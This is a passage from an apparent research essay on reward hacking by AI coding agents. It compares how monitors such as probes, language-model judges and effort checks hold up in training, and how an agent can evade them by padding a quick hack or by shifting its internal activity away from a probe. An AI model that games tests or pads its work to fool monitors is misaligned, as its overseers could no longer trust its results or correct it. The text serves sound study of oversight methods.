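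A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

Differences in how the monitors were trained may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. HackTrace was trained on the same kind of programming task that it later monitored, while the main probe in the November study was trained on relevant examples from other settings. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the same environment, it too suppressed hacking. In new training runs, however, the model's internal activity still drifted away from what that probe could detect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or a stronger model might defeat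 HackTrace, and they did not test attacks designed to do so.

A token cut-off would probably fare more like the word-frequency detector, since a model can write more and still use the hack. Penalising low-effort passes would also discourage efficient honest solutions. Wang and colleagues expect, but have not tested, that TRACE would fail in training as well, because a model penalised for high TRACE scores would learn hacks that pass only after the full reasoning.

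### Keeping the check independent

The simplest protection is to avoid using the effort check in training or to choose between versions of a model. Outside evaluators can help by withholding the baseline and cut-off until they publish the results, and by using different tasks in the next evaluation. This would give developers less to tune against while still letting readers judge the method.

Keeping a detector out of training has a drawback, because HackTrace suggests that training with a good detector can prevent a lot of hacking. Developers could use one detector in training and keep another for evaluation, but the two need to work differently. When the model in Jiang and colleagues' experiment evaded the word-frequency detector, HackTrace, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. In the November study, by contrast, the judge used in training lost 43% of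 its accuracy on three of the runs. Three other language model judges lost 30% to 34% on the same runs, so switching to one of them would have helped little.

An evaluator gains little by switching unpredictably between tokens, steps and elapsed time, because an agent can raise all three by padding. Combining a token count with file-access records or an occasional TRACE-style test would work better. Reading a random sample of passing runs would also help, because an agent can't avoid random selection by changing how much it writes, though reviewers can still make systematic mistakes when they read the runs.

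Developers can also drop flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Wong and colleagues found that this prevented the shift in internal activity when probes did the flagging, though the model still learned hacks that the probe could never detect. It made no difference when judges did the flagging. Dropping low-effort passes would similarly leave the high-effort hacks in place, as in the example of selection over several rounds.

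Padding may leave evidence, such as commands that contribute nothing to the result. But honest agents also do a lot of redundant work. Among the less efficient models that Bai and colleagues studied, around half of all file views and edits repeated an action on the same file. So a reviewer would often struggle to tell padding from ordinary inefficiency.

### Whether the price of padding matters

To evade the check, an agent has to give up some of what the hack saved, but this is usually very little money. Smékal's runs cost an average of 56 cents at the highest reasoning setting. If a hack cut that by 90%, padding the run back to normal would cost about 50 cents, or $500 for 1,000 runs. The agent doesn't pay for this, and a developer who wanted a better score would hardly notice the expense.

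Having to fill the time after a quick hack matters more when the agent was only trying to save effort, because it then finishes no sooner than an honest agent. This removes much of the reason to hack when the honest method is feasible.

The extra effort of padding a hack won't deter an agent that hacks because it can't do the task, which may be common since hack rates often rise with task difficulty. Training may not discourage long hacks either. In the programming experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues, the reward depended on the submitted solution and the monitor's verdict, not on how many tokens the agent used. Under a reward like that, a padded hack that passes earns as much as a short one, and more if the check would have caught the short one.
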